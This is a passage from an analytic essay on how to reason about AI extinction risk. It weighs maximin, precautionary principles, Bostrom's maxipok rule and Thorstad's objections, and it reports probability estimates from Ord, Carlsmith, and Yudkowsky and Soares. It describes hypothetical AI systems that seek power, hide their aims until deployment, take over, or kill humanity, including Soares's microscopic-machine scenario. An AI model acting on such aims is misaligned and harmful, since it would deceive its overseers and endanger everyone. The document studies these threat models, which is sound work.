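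Falsificationism counts too many disasters as possible. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened, some people feared it would create black holes that would swallow the Earth. A safety group replied that there was no consistent physical account in which such black holes were both stable and able to absorb matter. Betz thinks the collider is presumably safe, but he says the group's argument is invalid because there might be an account nobody had thought of. By that standard, it is very hard to rule out any disaster, and a rule to avoid every disaster that people cannot rule out would have stopped the collider.

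Betz proposes reporting possibilities in grades. Some are verified, meaning that someone has shown them to be consistent with current knowledge. Others are merely articulated, meaning that nobody has shown them to be possible or refuted them. Curry builds a scale of worst cases on this idea. A "plausible" worst case includes at most one assumption that borders on the impossible. A "possible" one includes several but survives attempts to refute it. A "conceivable" one sets every input to its extreme and does not survive such attempts. The Cold War planners who assumed the worst about every Soviet intention and weapon were using something close to a "conceivable" worst case. Curry warns that the grades are not probabilities, so a verified possibility may still be very improbable.

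Katzav argues that when a method threatens to be unreliable and informs important policy, scientists should replace or improve it even if it is the best they have. His example is the great Atlantic current that carries warm water north. Climate models from about 2010 could simulate its collapse this century only by adding roughly ten times as much fresh water as the best estimates of what had caused past collapses. Nobody knew how far this flaw distorted the forecasts, so any probability taken from them was unreliable by an unknown amount. Betz makes a similar complaint about expert opinion. He uses the term "guru fallacy" for accepting an expert's probability without evidence that the expert has relevant skill at that particular question.

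### Maximin and Gardiner's four conditions

Knowing which outcomes are possible is not enough to decide what to do. Maximin is a rule for deciding that requires only a ranking of outcomes from best to worst, without probabilities. But it is a poor general rule, as an example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* shows. In the example, higher numbers are better.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
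|---|---|---|
| Option A | 7 | 6 |
| Option B | 15 | 5 |

The worst outcome is 6 for A and 5 for B, so A is the maximin choice. Choosing A gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. If Scenario 1 had a 99 per cent chance, the expected value would be 14.9 for B and only 6.99 for A.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed using maximin only where it is more plausible. He took three conditions from John Rawls's theory of justice and added a fourth:

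- nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- the people deciding care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that caution guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable worst outcomes;
- the outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Gardiner offered the result as a precautionary principle, one of a family of rules for acting against a serious harm before science has confirmed it. His example is a choice between an option that brings either $100 or a bullet and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without any idea of the odds, most people would take the second. *There is no core to precaution* argues that no single rule captures what people mean by precaution, citing the varied safety practices of navigators. This challenges the claim that Gardiner found the essence of precaution, but his conditions could still be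 good ones for using maximin.

Gardiner thought one could reasonably argue that climate change and genetically modified crops met all four conditions. In his discussion of the principle in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Cass Sunstein remarks that the crops example now looks badly out of date. So people can think a danger meets the conditions and later worry about it much less.

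### How the AI case fares

Of the conditions for worst-case reasoning, the absence of reliable probabilities looks the easiest for AI to meet. Sunstein doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next fifty years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, likewise holds that AI's outcomes are too uncertain for ordinary risk management. However, Howell does not infer that society should avoid the worst case, but accepts that some harm is inevitable while people learn about the technology and favours rules for particular uses.

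Sunstein also thinks that complete ignorance is rare. People can often say that a risk is, for example, between 1 and 5 per cent. Anyone who accepted those bounds for human extinction could multiply them by eight billion people to get an expected toll of 80 million to 400 million deaths, then compare either figure with the cost of prevention without using maximin. So could someone who trusts their own p(doom) of 20 per cent, with a correspondingly higher toll. Gardiner's principle is for people who think such numbers are worthless, so a speaker who cites both a p(doom) and the principle has to explain how reliable the number is.

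The hardest condition for AI to meet is that we would lose little by taking the precaution. Sunstein says that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He adds that if the condition were met, the principle would be close to trivial, since everyone agrees to remove a possible catastrophe when they lose almost nothing by doing so. How much we would lose depends on the precaution. Testing a system for dangerous abilities before release might delay a company by a few weeks, while a permanent worldwide ban would give up every cure and invention that the technology might have brought.

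According to the encyclopedia, the economist Jonathan Aldred reads the condition differently. He holds that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them, so people can "care little" about large gains when the alternative is bad enough. Extinction is an obvious candidate. But some of AI's promised gains are saved lives, so a defender of caution would have to say that no number of lives saved by medicine could outweigh a possibility of extinction, whatever its probability, and few people reason that way about other dangers.

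Extinction is plainly unacceptable, but the cautious option must also guarantee an acceptable minimum, and it may not. Hansson's example of a dying lake, which the encyclopedia retells, shows why this matters. Officials can add iron acetate to the lake, which would harm animals that drink the water, or do nothing. One group of scientists thinks the chemical will save the lake, another thinks the lake will recover anyway, and a third thinks it will die whatever anyone does. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the outcomes are as follows:

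| | The chemical saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chemical | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Following maximin means doing nothing, because adding the chemical could end with a dead lake and sick animals. Another rule, minimax regret, is to choose the option that could fall least short of the best choice in the same column. The largest shortfall is 5 for adding the chemical and 7 for doing nothing, so following this rule means adding it. Hansson regards maximin as the precautionary rule, although many people would have expected precaution to mean treating the lake.

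A worldwide halt to AI resembles the chemical if the halt might fail, for example because a secret project continued. The worst outcome of halting would then be extinction after years without AI's benefits. This is slightly worse than extinction alone, so maximin would recommend against the halt. That is a silly reason to reject it, since the added loss is tiny next to extinction, but it shows that Gardiner's principle supports a precaution only when the precaution is reliable enough that extinction is no longer a realistic outcome. The same problem arises if humanity might die out from another cause that only AI could have prevented.

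The principle applies only to realistic threats, so a bare possibility is not enough to invoke it. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, says that writers on precaution all seem to accept a threshold of this kind, which one of them calls the "anti-paranoia requirement". Many also hold that less evidence is needed to justify action against a worse harm. Hopster accepts this only for threats that have already passed the threshold, because otherwise anyone could justify acting on a fantasy by describing a larger disaster. The fear that 5G telephone networks will ruin people's health does not pass the threshold, so the number of people who use telephones gives no reason to act on it.

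How to apply the threshold without probabilities is less clear. The encyclopedia describes the philosopher David Resnik's proposal to judge threats by criteria such as coherence, explanatory power, analogy and precedent. The AI argument does fairly well on explanation, because the thesis about shared sub-goals gives a reason why a system might act against people. It does badly on precedent. Pinker would say that it also fails on coherence, and Häggström would disagree. Resnik adds that a threat can be plausible without being even minimally probable. If so, an AI catastrophe could pass his test and still be so improbable that Mueller would tell everyone to ignore it.

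### Sunstein's charge that precaution forbids everything

Sunstein's best-known objection is to a much stronger principle, which demands regulation of anything that might endanger people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. But regulation can also create risks. A ban on a pesticide might lead to a poor harvest, and a ban on AI might leave a disease uncured. The principle therefore forbids both regulating and not regulating, so it gives no guidance.

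Defenders answer that hardly anyone holds that principle. Most versions apply only to severe harms, and the risks of acting and of waiting are usually unequal. They cite historical studies in which waiting did far more damage, but those studies examined early warnings that people had ignored, so they were likely to favour precaution. Defenders also accept a rule of proportionality, which Hopster takes from the philosopher Daniel Steel, that a precaution should not be worse than the harm it is meant to prevent. This answers the charge of paralysis. But people disagree about how the two compare in the case of AI, and the rule does not tell them how to make the comparison without probabilities.

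Sunstein's objection about budgets is harder to answer. A society might face twenty possible catastrophes of unknown probability and twenty lesser dangers, some with a 90 per cent chance of happening. Under maximin, it would spend heavily on the catastrophes, and removing even one might leave no money for the dangers that are almost certain. A *Short Cuts* column in the London Review of Books made the same complaint about Clarke, who had suggested thinking of nursing homes as excellent terrorist targets. The column asked how many other priorities people should shelve to prepare for the worst.

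Sunstein ultimately accepts some precaution against AI. He thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's and avoiding it would not entail extremely large losses. He considers strong protective measures reasonable when the probabilities of a genuine catastrophe are unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he gives AI as an example. If people end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "so be it". He does not specify the measures, but a ban that gave up the gains he describes would seem to fail his own test.

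### Hansson's symmetry tests applied to AI

Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, examines arguments that rest on the bare possibility of an outcome, which he calls "mere possibility arguments". His subject is nanotechnology. Critics said it might produce machines that replace the human race, and supporters said it might cure major diseases. In the negative form of the argument, A can lead to B and B should not happen, so nobody should do A. The positive form has the same structure, with a good outcome in place of the bad one.

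Hansson thinks such arguments sometimes succeed. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol and, for fun, prepares to fire it at his own head. Someone warns him that it could be loaded. He should put it down, even though there is no reason to think it is loaded. He loses nothing by doing so, as in the cases that meet Gardiner's condition about gains. Schneier's worry about acting pre-emptively concerns precautions that are themselves dangerous, such as attacking a country that might be planning an attack.

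Anyone can produce an unlimited number of bare possibility arguments. For example, almost any action could start a quarrel that ends in a war. To address this problem, Hansson proposes two tests, which look for an equally good argument on the other side.

Hansson's test of alternative effects is whether an action could also lead to an opposite outcome that is no less plausible and at least as important. Take the argument that nobody should build advanced AI because it could cause human extinction. An opponent replies that advanced AI could also produce medicines that save many lives, and that people would die if those medicines were delayed. The medicines are surely no less plausible than extinction, but they must also be at least as important. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI medicine would save five million people a year and that a pause would delay it by ten years. The pause would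 lead to 50 million deaths, while extinction would kill eight billion people, 160 times as many. The reply therefore does not defeat the original argument under this test.

But this does not establish that the pause is right. If it were certain to prevent extinction, it would save many times the 50 million lives lost because of it. If it lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million, it would save only 8,000 lives on average. On these figures, and counting only people now alive, the pause must lower the chance by more than 0.625 percentage points to save more lives than are lost. Someone who refuses to use probabilities cannot say whether it does. They can appeal to the size of the loss alone, but then they face the problem known as Pascal's mugging, in which a large enough imagined loss justifies almost anything.

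An opponent could also return to the plague that would kill everyone unless AI found a cure, an outcome as important as extinction by AI. Hansson treats two outcomes as equally plausible in the test when nobody can tell which is more plausible. If that is true here, the argument against building AI fails, although he notes that this is not enough to show that anyone should build it. To rescue the argument, a defender must give reasons for thinking extinction by AI more plausible than extinction by a plague that only AI could stop, which is a judgement about likelihood even without a number. For example, a plague might leave survivors in remote places, whereas a hostile AI system might look for them.

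Hansson's other test, of alternative causes, is to check whether B is just as plausible without A. This test counts against some arguments for AI. He considers the claim that nanotechnology deserves support because it could make desalination cheap, and replies that nobody knows whether the solution would come from nanotechnology or some other field. Likewise, if specialised drug-design programs could find the same cures, the hope of those cures is no reason to build a system that can outwit its makers. A pause on the most general systems might then delay medicine very little, and the number of deaths would be lower than the 50 million in the example.

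The test also works against some proposals for caution. If one country stops developing AI and its rivals continue, extinction may be no less plausible, so the mere possibility of extinction gives that country no reason to stop alone. The country could still have a reason to seek an agreement that binds its rivals.

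## The case from irreversibility: Bostrom's maxipok rule

The calculation that compared a pause in AI development with 50 million deaths from delayed medicine counted only people alive today. Philosophers who give extinction special weight think this leaves out most of the loss from extinction. Survivors can rebuild a city and perhaps a civilisation, but extinction is permanent and also prevents every life that would otherwise have followed.

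### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. Most people would be right if only deaths counted. With today's population of eight billion, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people, and the second would kill only 80 million more. But civilisation is a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion, so the war that kills everyone would also prevent nearly all of human history.

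*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) found that Parfit was right about what most people think. Its 2,507 British and American respondents wanted to prevent extinction, but most did not find it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left some survivors. More respondents found extinction uniquely bad when asked about an animal species, or when prompted to consider long-term consequences. The effect of the prompt suggests that many had probably not been thinking about the distant future, though the prompt may also have hinted at the expected answer.

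Some philosophers reject Parfit's conclusion even after thinking about the future. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) cites Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who holds that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of people from being born. On this view, never existing deprives nobody of anything, so the war that kills everyone is worse mainly because of what happens to the last 80 million. Parfit thought such views deeply mistaken, but not obviously so. Others regret the end of art, science and shared projects. This gives them a reason to fear extinction without counting unborn people, but it doesn't provide a number to use in an expected-value calculation.

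### Bostrom's count of future lives

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* quantifies Parfit's comparison. His definition of existential risk refers to intelligent life that began on Earth and does not mention human beings, so the replacement of humanity by worthy successors might not count as a catastrophe.

Bostrom starts from a future that he considers conservative, in which a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. He then supposes that someone lowers the chance of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point, which is one in 100 million, or 10⁻⁸. The expected gain is

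10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸,

or 100 million lives.

If 10¹⁶ future lives count equally, the pause in the earlier example, which causes 50 million deaths, need only lower the chance of extinction by half of a millionth of a percentage point, instead of 0.625 percentage points. Few people could tell whether a policy had an effect that small, or whether it raised or lowered the risk.

### What maxipok tells people to do

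Bostrom derives from this arithmetic a rule he calls maxipok: "Maximise the probability of an 'OK outcome'", where an OK outcome is any that avoids existential catastrophe. He limits the rule to people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind, so it does not justify parents neglecting their children. He also presents it as a rule of thumb, because people have moral aims besides preventing existential catastrophe. He had been blunter in his earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he wrote that reducing existential risk should be priority "number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians who want the largest total of happiness and are neutral about risk.

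Maxipok ranks actions by how much they change the probability of catastrophe. Suppose one programme lowers that probability from 20 per cent to 19.9 per cent and another lowers it from 0.2 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Maxipok ranks them equally because both lower it by 0.1 percentage points, even though the initial risk is a hundred times greater in the first case. Maximin ignores probabilities. Bostrom jokes that it would have everyone party as if there were no tomorrow, since no action can rule out extinction.

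Applying maxipok takes more than showing that a catastrophe is possible. Someone who has shown only that AI could cause extinction doesn't yet know whether a pause would lower the total chance of catastrophe or raise it, for instance by letting a less careful developer get ahead. They can rank two policies without exact figures, but they still have to judge which one makes catastrophe less likely.

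The danger need not be likely, however. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 and a policy halves it, the expected gain is 500 billion lives by Bostrom's count. The case for maxipok therefore rests on the stakes. The probability of catastrophe matters only because it limits how much a policy can reduce the risk, since no policy can lower a one-in-a-billion chance by more than one in a billion.

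Most people would need a much higher probability of extinction before making its prevention the top priority. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* reports surveys in which the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent and the median Chinese respondent put it at 15 per cent. The median respondent said the chance would have to be about 30 per cent for preventing extinction to be society's highest priority. Respondents wanted governments to spend much more on preventing it, but as one priority among others such as healthcare and education. An advocate of maxipok would say that they give too little weight to the future, as Parfit thought most people do.

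### The economists' argument for keeping options open

Economists have a separate argument for caution about irreversible acts that doesn't depend on counting future lives. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published it in 1974, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. They considered decisions such as whether to develop wild land. A government that leaves the land alone can still develop it later, but it cannot get the wilderness back after developing it.

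In a two-period example with invented values, a government could clear a forest for farming now or later. There is a 50 per cent chance that the forest contains valuable species, but nobody will know whether it does until the second period.

| | First period | Second period, if the species are valuable | Second period, if they are not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 40 | 120 | 10 |
| Farmland | 60 | 60 | 60 |

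Clearing the forest at once gives 60 + 60 = 120. Promising today to keep it forever gives 40 plus an average of 65, or 105. If these were the only choices, the government should clear it. But it could also keep the forest for one period, find out about the species, and then decide. It would keep the forest if the species were valuable and farm the land if they were not, which gives

40 + (0.5 × 120) + (0.5 × 60) = 130.

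Waiting is now the best choice. It beats a promise to keep the forest forever by 25 points, and this difference is the option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that this value is never negative, since a government can always ignore what it learns and do what it would have done anyway. The result also doesn't depend on risk aversion.

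According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, option value arises only when the benefits are uncertain, the act is irreversible, and waiting brings information. To decide whether to wait, the government also needs to estimate how likely the species is to be valuable. If the chance were below one in three, clearing the forest at once would be best, because waiting costs 20 in the first period.

Releasing an AI system that nobody could later switch off resembles clearing the forest. The argument favours delay if researchers are likely to learn in the meantime whether such systems are safe, and would act on what they learned. It gives much less support to a permanent ban, which resembles the promise to keep the forest forever. Delay can also do permanent harm. The OECD makes this point about climate change, where acting early means spending money that can't be recovered, while waiting allows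 irreversible warming. In the AI case, a cure found after a pause could not help people who had died of the disease during it.

Bostrom uses a similar idea to support his own rule. He argues that people may be badly confused about what is valuable, so they should preserve humanity's ability to find out and to act on the answer. Someone who distrusts the figure of 10¹⁶ lives could accept this argument, but it doesn't establish that extinction outweighs everything else.

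### Thorstad's objection: other dangers remain

Bostrom's sum assumes that if humanity avoids one catastrophe, it goes on to enjoy the next billion years. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who think existential risk is high cannot assume this, because some other catastrophe would probably follow. In *High risk, low reward* he begins with a model from Ord in which every century of human life has the same value and carries the same risk of extinction. If v is the value of a century and r is the risk in each, the expected value of the future is

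v(1 − r) / r.

At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the expected future is four centuries. If humanity were certain to survive this century, the expected future would be five centuries, this one plus an average of four more. Removing all of this century's risk therefore adds one century. At a risk of 1 per cent, removing this century's risk also adds one century, raising the expected future from 99 centuries to 100. All values in the next table are in centuries of human life.

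| Risk in every century | Expected future | Gain from removing this century's risk | Gain from lowering it by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 4 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 per cent | 49 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 per cent | 99 | 1 | 1 |

The last column shows Thorstad's most surprising result, which is that a one-point reduction in risk is worth less when the risk is higher, because the people it saves can expect a shorter future. In this model, a warning of high risk therefore weakens the case for maxipok, though most people would expect it to strengthen the case.

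With Bostrom's population of a billion and a risk of 20 per cent per century, lowering this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth about 50 lives instead of 100 million. Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) explains that Bostrom's figure is right only if the reduction applies to the total risk over a billion years, whereas people today can mostly affect the risk in their own century. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk in each century would have to be below about two in a million. Even a tiny reduction in the total risk would therefore require an enormous reduction in the risk in every century.

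The number of future people is also uncertain. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which women continue to have fewer than two children on average and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even without a catastrophe. He acknowledges that projections over such long periods may be wrong.

The value that remains can still be large. If a century contains ten billion lives, lowering a 20 per cent risk by a tenth would be worth a tenth of that century, or a billion lives. The pause in the example would have to lower this century's risk by more than 0.1 percentage points to make up for 50 million deaths. That threshold is lower than the 0.625 points needed when only living people count, but 200,000 times higher than the one based on Bostrom's figure. Thorstad concludes that reducing existential risk may be well worth doing, but may not be astronomically more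 valuable than, say, relieving poverty.

### Replies about a safer future

Defenders of Bostrom's view can drop the assumption that risk stays the same forever. Many believe humanity is in a "time of perils", when new technology makes extinction unusually likely, and that the risk will fall sharply if people survive it. Thorstad agrees that this would rescue the argument if the dangerous period were short and the later risk very low. With a risk of 20 per cent a century during the dangerous period and 0.1 per cent a century afterwards, lowering this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries if the period lasts two centuries, but only 2.8 if it lasts ten and 0.1 if it lasts fifty.

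Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. He thinks the hope that humanity will become wiser is too vague to support a fall of that size. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural existential risk this century at about one in 10,000, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole. A machine able to take over the Earth could probably reach a colony on Mars too. Leopold Aschenbrenner has an economic model in which richer societies spend more on safety, but Thorstad objects that it ties risk to consumption when the main dangers come from technology.

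He deliberately leaves out the argument that advanced AI could end the time of perils by managing the other risks. This omission matters for AI risk because, if a controllable superintelligence would make humanity safe from nearly everything else, avoiding an AI catastrophe could lead to a very long future.

The blog post *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that even if Thorstad's model made risk reduction a hundred times less valuable, it would still easily beat other good causes. It adds that his conclusion requires near certainty that risk will never fall almost to zero. For example, by Thorstad's own figures, lowering the present risk by a tenth would be worth 160 centuries if risk fell to 0.01 per cent per century after two centuries. Someone who gives that future a 1 per cent chance, and otherwise expects a constant 20 per cent risk per century, should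 value the reduction at about 1.7 centuries, or 17 times what they would if they were certain of the constant risk.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. A constant risk implies a very low chance. Even at 1 per cent a century, the chance of surviving a million years is about 2 in 10⁴⁴. Beckstead's point is a good reason not to be sure that risk will stay constant, but it is not evidence that risk will fall soon. The example with 1.7 centuries also leads back to the problem of small chances of huge outcomes, because most of its value comes from a future that someone with those beliefs considers very unlikely.

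### Futures that are neither good nor ruined

In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi accept that the distant future matters enormously but reject maxipok. They object that it divides outcomes into catastrophes and everything else, and ignores how good the future would be if catastrophe is avoided. They imagine that terrorists have a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction with biological weapons. A strong world government would remove that risk but also reduce cultural diversity and lock in more authoritarian rule, making the future 5 per cent worse for as long as it lasts.

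If a good future is worth 100, the expected value without the government is 0.99 × 100 = 99. With the government, an OK outcome is certain but worth only 95. Maxipok recommends the government because it raises the probability of an OK outcome from 99 to 100 per cent, even though the expected value is lower. MacAskill and Assadi divide an action's effect into the change in the chance of catastrophe, which adds 1 here, and the change in the value of survival, which subtracts 5.

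Maxipok would be safe to follow if almost every possible future were either close to worthless or close to the best. In a 2013 reply to Beckstead, Bostrom wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful when likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. He suggested they might, because many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best path. MacAskill and Assadi answer that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care. Different groups might also divide up the resources of space, some using them well and others badly, so the total value could fall anywhere between the two extremes.

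A defender of maxipok could reply that extinction is permanent, whereas lesser harms fade with time. If the world government lasted only a few centuries of a very long future, the 5 per cent loss would nearly vanish and maxipok would give the right answer. MacAskill and Assadi respond that AI could enforce one set of laws or values indefinitely. They consider this at least as likely to happen this century as extinction, though they don't derive that comparison. They add that if only extinction had lasting effects, people should aim for the survival of civilisation in any form. An AI takeover that killed everyone might not count against that aim, since the machines would carry on.

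Bostrom offers maxipok as a rule of thumb, so one counterexample does not refute it. The objection is serious only if choices like the one about world government are common. They may be common in AI policy, because a plan to prevent extinction by giving one government or company control over the technology presents much the same choice.

### Cremer and Kemp on expected value

Cremer and Kemp's more basic complaint is that people who study existential risk calculate expected values where they know least about the probabilities. Their main example is another of Bostrom's calculations. He gives a 1 per cent chance to an estimate of 10⁵⁴ for the scale of future life, much of it in computers, and concludes that lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. With a number that large, almost any guess about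 a policy's effect yields a huge estimated benefit. Readers may mistake the answer for a scientific result, although it rests on guesses and on a particular view of what is valuable.

That view also affects what counts as an OK outcome. Cremer and Kemp note that under Bostrom's definition, a world where people lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress would have suffered an existential catastrophe. Many people would call that a good outcome. Two people who agree on every probability could therefore apply maxipok in opposite ways. If a permanent ban on advanced AI kept humanity from ever fully developing its technology, it could be a catastrophe by Bostrom's standard and an excellent result by someone else's.

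Ord tries to avoid this disagreement by leaving humanity's potential undefined. He would first make the world safe and then give people time to reflect on what they want. Cremer and Kemp answer that nobody can identify threats to that potential without some idea of what it is. They accept that extinction is an easier case, because most people would agree it should be avoided, and recommend studying it separately from disputes about the ideal future. The objection about hidden values is therefore much weaker for human extinction, but the doubt about the probabilities remains.

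Defenders usually answer that doubt, and the worry about tiny chances, by saying that an AI catastrophe this century is likely enough to justify considerable action. Cremer and Kemp distrust the probability estimates, and they think this reply sidesteps the general problem because it gives no guidance about dangers that really are improbable. But if the estimates for AI are even roughly right, the danger is worth taking seriously without appealing to 10¹⁶ future lives.

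## The case that AI extinction is likely enough to need no worst-case argument

Some people who warn about AI argue that a catastrophe is fairly likely, so they reject the charge that they reason from mere possibility. The estimates they endorse range from about 5 per cent to near certainty. Mueller said he would take a terrorist atomic attack very seriously if its chance were even 1 per cent, so his critique gives reason to ask where these estimates come from, but not to dismiss a danger this likely.

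### Ord's estimate of one in ten

Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years at about one in ten, which makes AI the largest part of the one in six he gives for all existential risk. In *The Precipice*, he starts from what he takes to be the general expert view, that AI systems have about an even chance of outperforming people at almost every task this century. He then argues that nobody should be shocked if such systems took over humanity's future, given how hard it looks to align their aims with ours. His estimates imply about a one in five chance of catastrophe if such systems are developed, since 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

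A critic can compare the even chance with surveys of AI researchers. The one-in-five figure is harder to check because it combines three questions: whether the systems would have harmful aims, whether they would act on them, and whether anyone could stop them. Ord warns that his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI means a range of roughly 3 to 30 per cent.

### Carlsmith's six premises

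In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives a separate probability for each of these questions. The report considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. He worries that power would help such a system with almost any aim, which is the thesis about shared sub-goals that Kasirzadeh described. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker for work on AI risk, and left in 2025 to join the AI company Anthropic.

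All six premises concern the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. Carlsmith puts the probability that APS systems become possible and affordable to build at 65 per cent. He does not argue for this figure, and invites readers to substitute their own forecasts of AI progress. He puts the probability of strong incentives to build them at 80 per cent, because planning and an understanding of the world help with so many tasks. Most of the other 20 per cent covers futures in which collections of specialised programs do the same work.

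The next premise is that alignment, which here means making a system that does not seek power in ways its developers never intended, is much harder than building a system that would seek power but still looks attractive to deploy. Carlsmith gives this a probability of 40 per cent. Alignment could be hard because developers select systems that behave well on some measure, without directly controlling or understanding their aims. But ordinary testing might expose many dangerous systems, and only a fairly specific kind of system would hide its aims until release.

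If alignment is that hard, he sees a 65 per cent chance that deployed systems will seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage in total. Smaller accidents might warn developers in time, but he expects the less careful ones to go ahead anyway and put pressure on the rest. He then sees a 40 per cent chance that the problem will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. Damage of $1 trillion, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of control of the world, and governments might respond to it with bans. Finally, he sees a 95 per cent chance that this loss of power would be an existential catastrophe.

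| Premise | Chance, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible | 65 per cent | 65 per cent |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80 per cent | 52 per cent |
| Alignment is much harder than building a system that only looks safe | 40 per cent | 20.8 per cent |
| Deployed systems seek power and do great damage | 65 per cent | 13.5 per cent |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 40 per cent | 5.4 per cent |
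| This is an existential catastrophe | 95 per cent | 5.1 per cent |

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for disasters that do not fit all six premises, such as one caused by a system someone built out of curiosity. He gives no separate figure for extinction.

The total would rise to 20.6 per cent if the two premises at 40 per cent were both raised to 80 per cent, and fall to 1.3 per cent if both were lowered to 20 per cent. Carlsmith got totals of about 1 and 40 per cent when he used low and high settings for all the premises. He admits that his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood.

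In May 2022 he added a note raising the estimate to more than 10 per cent but gave no new figures for the premises. Faster AI progress alone could not explain the change, because even if feasibility and incentives were both certain, the other four figures would multiply to only 9.9 per cent. He must have raised at least one of those four, or included disasters that do not fit the premises.

A critic who thinks testing would catch dangerous systems can lower the alignment figure and recalculate the total. But no data determine any of the six numbers, and Carlsmith calls them subjective and unstable. He also has more general doubts, because very specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong and most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it.

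### Yudkowsky and Soares: disaster as the default

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think such estimates are far too low. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence, a system that outperforms humanity at nearly every mental task, would kill everyone if it were built with methods like today's. Their claim is conditional on someone building one, and they want governments to prevent that.

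Training adjusts billions of numbers until an AI system performs well, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will want. They compare training with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants and produced people who use contraception. They expect AI systems to end up with equally unintended wants. They argue that few of the things a system might want would be best achieved by keeping people alive, so it would probably put the Earth's resources to some other use.

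Proponents of this view think people would lose a conflict with a superintelligence, just as an amateur loses to a strong chess program even though nobody can predict its moves. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody would survive the first failure with a superintelligence to learn from it. This is an argument about likelihood, since its central claim is that most routes lead to extinction. A critic can dispute the comparison between AI training and evolution, for example, because developers can watch for unwanted aims and try to correct them, which evolution did not do.

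Soares had earlier put numbers on his disagreement with Carlsmith. His *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* used a shorter version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65 per cent | 85 per cent |
| Alignment is much harder than building a system that only looks safe | 35 per cent | 95 per cent |
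| Such systems cause an existential catastrophe | 20 per cent | 95 per cent |
| Product | about 5 per cent | about 77 per cent |

The largest disagreement is over whether misaligned systems would cause a catastrophe. Soares thinks few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so he does not expect a warning disaster. He imagines a system designing microscopic machines that spread into everyone's blood and then kill them all at once. Even if a warning came, he expects people to waste it. He notes that the coronavirus pandemic cost about $10 trillion and predicts that governments still will not ban risky experiments on viruses.

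Carlsmith found the pandemic example fairly compelling, but replied that much smaller nuclear accidents, at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, provoked a strong reaction. He also doubted that abilities would jump so suddenly. The first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and it took time before any could cross the Atlantic. Critics can examine both disagreements by studying how governments have responded to past disasters and how quickly AI systems gain dangerous abilities.

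### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask how humanity could survive and give four answers:

- scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful (a "technical plateau");
- humanity bans the research that would make it so (a "cultural plateau");
- extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity (alignment);
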